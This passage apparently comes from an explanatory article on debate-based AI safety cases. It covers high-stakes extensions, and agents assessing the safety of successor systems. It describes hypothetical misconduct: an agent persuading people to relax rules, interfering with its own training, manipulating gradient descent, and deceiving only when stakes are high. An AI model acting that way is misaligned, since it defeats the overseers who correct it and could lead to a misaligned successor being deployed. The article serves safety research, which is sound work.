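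Replying to a sceptical comment, Buhl had already called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch. She said she and her colleagues hadn't put enough emphasis on the possibility that the set-up might not stay in place. The agent might persuade people to relax the rules, or interfere with its own continued training inside the datacentre. They had spent less time on this claim because they eventually wanted to cover high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument. She still thought there could be a useful period in which other controls handled these problems and debate helped catch subtler sabotage.

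### Extending the argument to higher stakes

When a single answer can be catastrophic, retraining afterwards is too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system generate many candidate actions and check them, using techniques like those in continued training, before it carries any out. If the policy errs on one action in 1,000 and this check removes 99 per cent of the errors, one bad action in 100,000 gets through. But an error that the judge always accepts gets through every time, so the method only partly replaces the low-stakes assumption.

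They also hope that strong evidence for the first two claims would support conclusions beyond the average error rate. A method for finding bad contexts could also produce training questions that closely resemble real use, leaving fewer surprises. A very low error rate might be a sign that the model is trying to do what people want, or at least isn't seriously misaligned. Human judges might make fewer mistakes about the most serious errors, so their remaining mistakes would matter little. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in these ideas.

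The last hope is especially uncertain for rarely checked branches. A serious error may be easier for a judge to recognise, but only if the judge sees it. A policy that deceives only when the stakes are high would also produce the opposite pattern, with few errors overall and the worst ones in the cases that matter most.

### When the agent's research is about safety

The datacentre example may also have higher stakes than it seems. The agent can't directly affect the outside world, but the company may use its paper to decide whether to deploy a more powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. An overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned successor before anyone finds the error. D would then include the damage done by that successor.

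This could happen without sabotage. In physics, later experiments expose many mistakes, even ones that a whole field has accepted. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake may be deployment itself, and people may not get a second attempt. Continued training can't make up for this, because it corrects errors only after they are discovered.

An assumption that was true for earlier systems may also fail for the next one. The debate sketch assumes that its agent can't manipulate gradient descent, the process that updates its weights, on the grounds that the agent isn't extremely superhuman. If a successor learns to manipulate it, every paper that relied on the same assumption becomes unreliable at the same time.

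Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results. These results would be scored by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then examine a much larger share of the evidence behind a safety assessment. But a good score would show only that the new results preserved the original conclusions, including any wrong ones.
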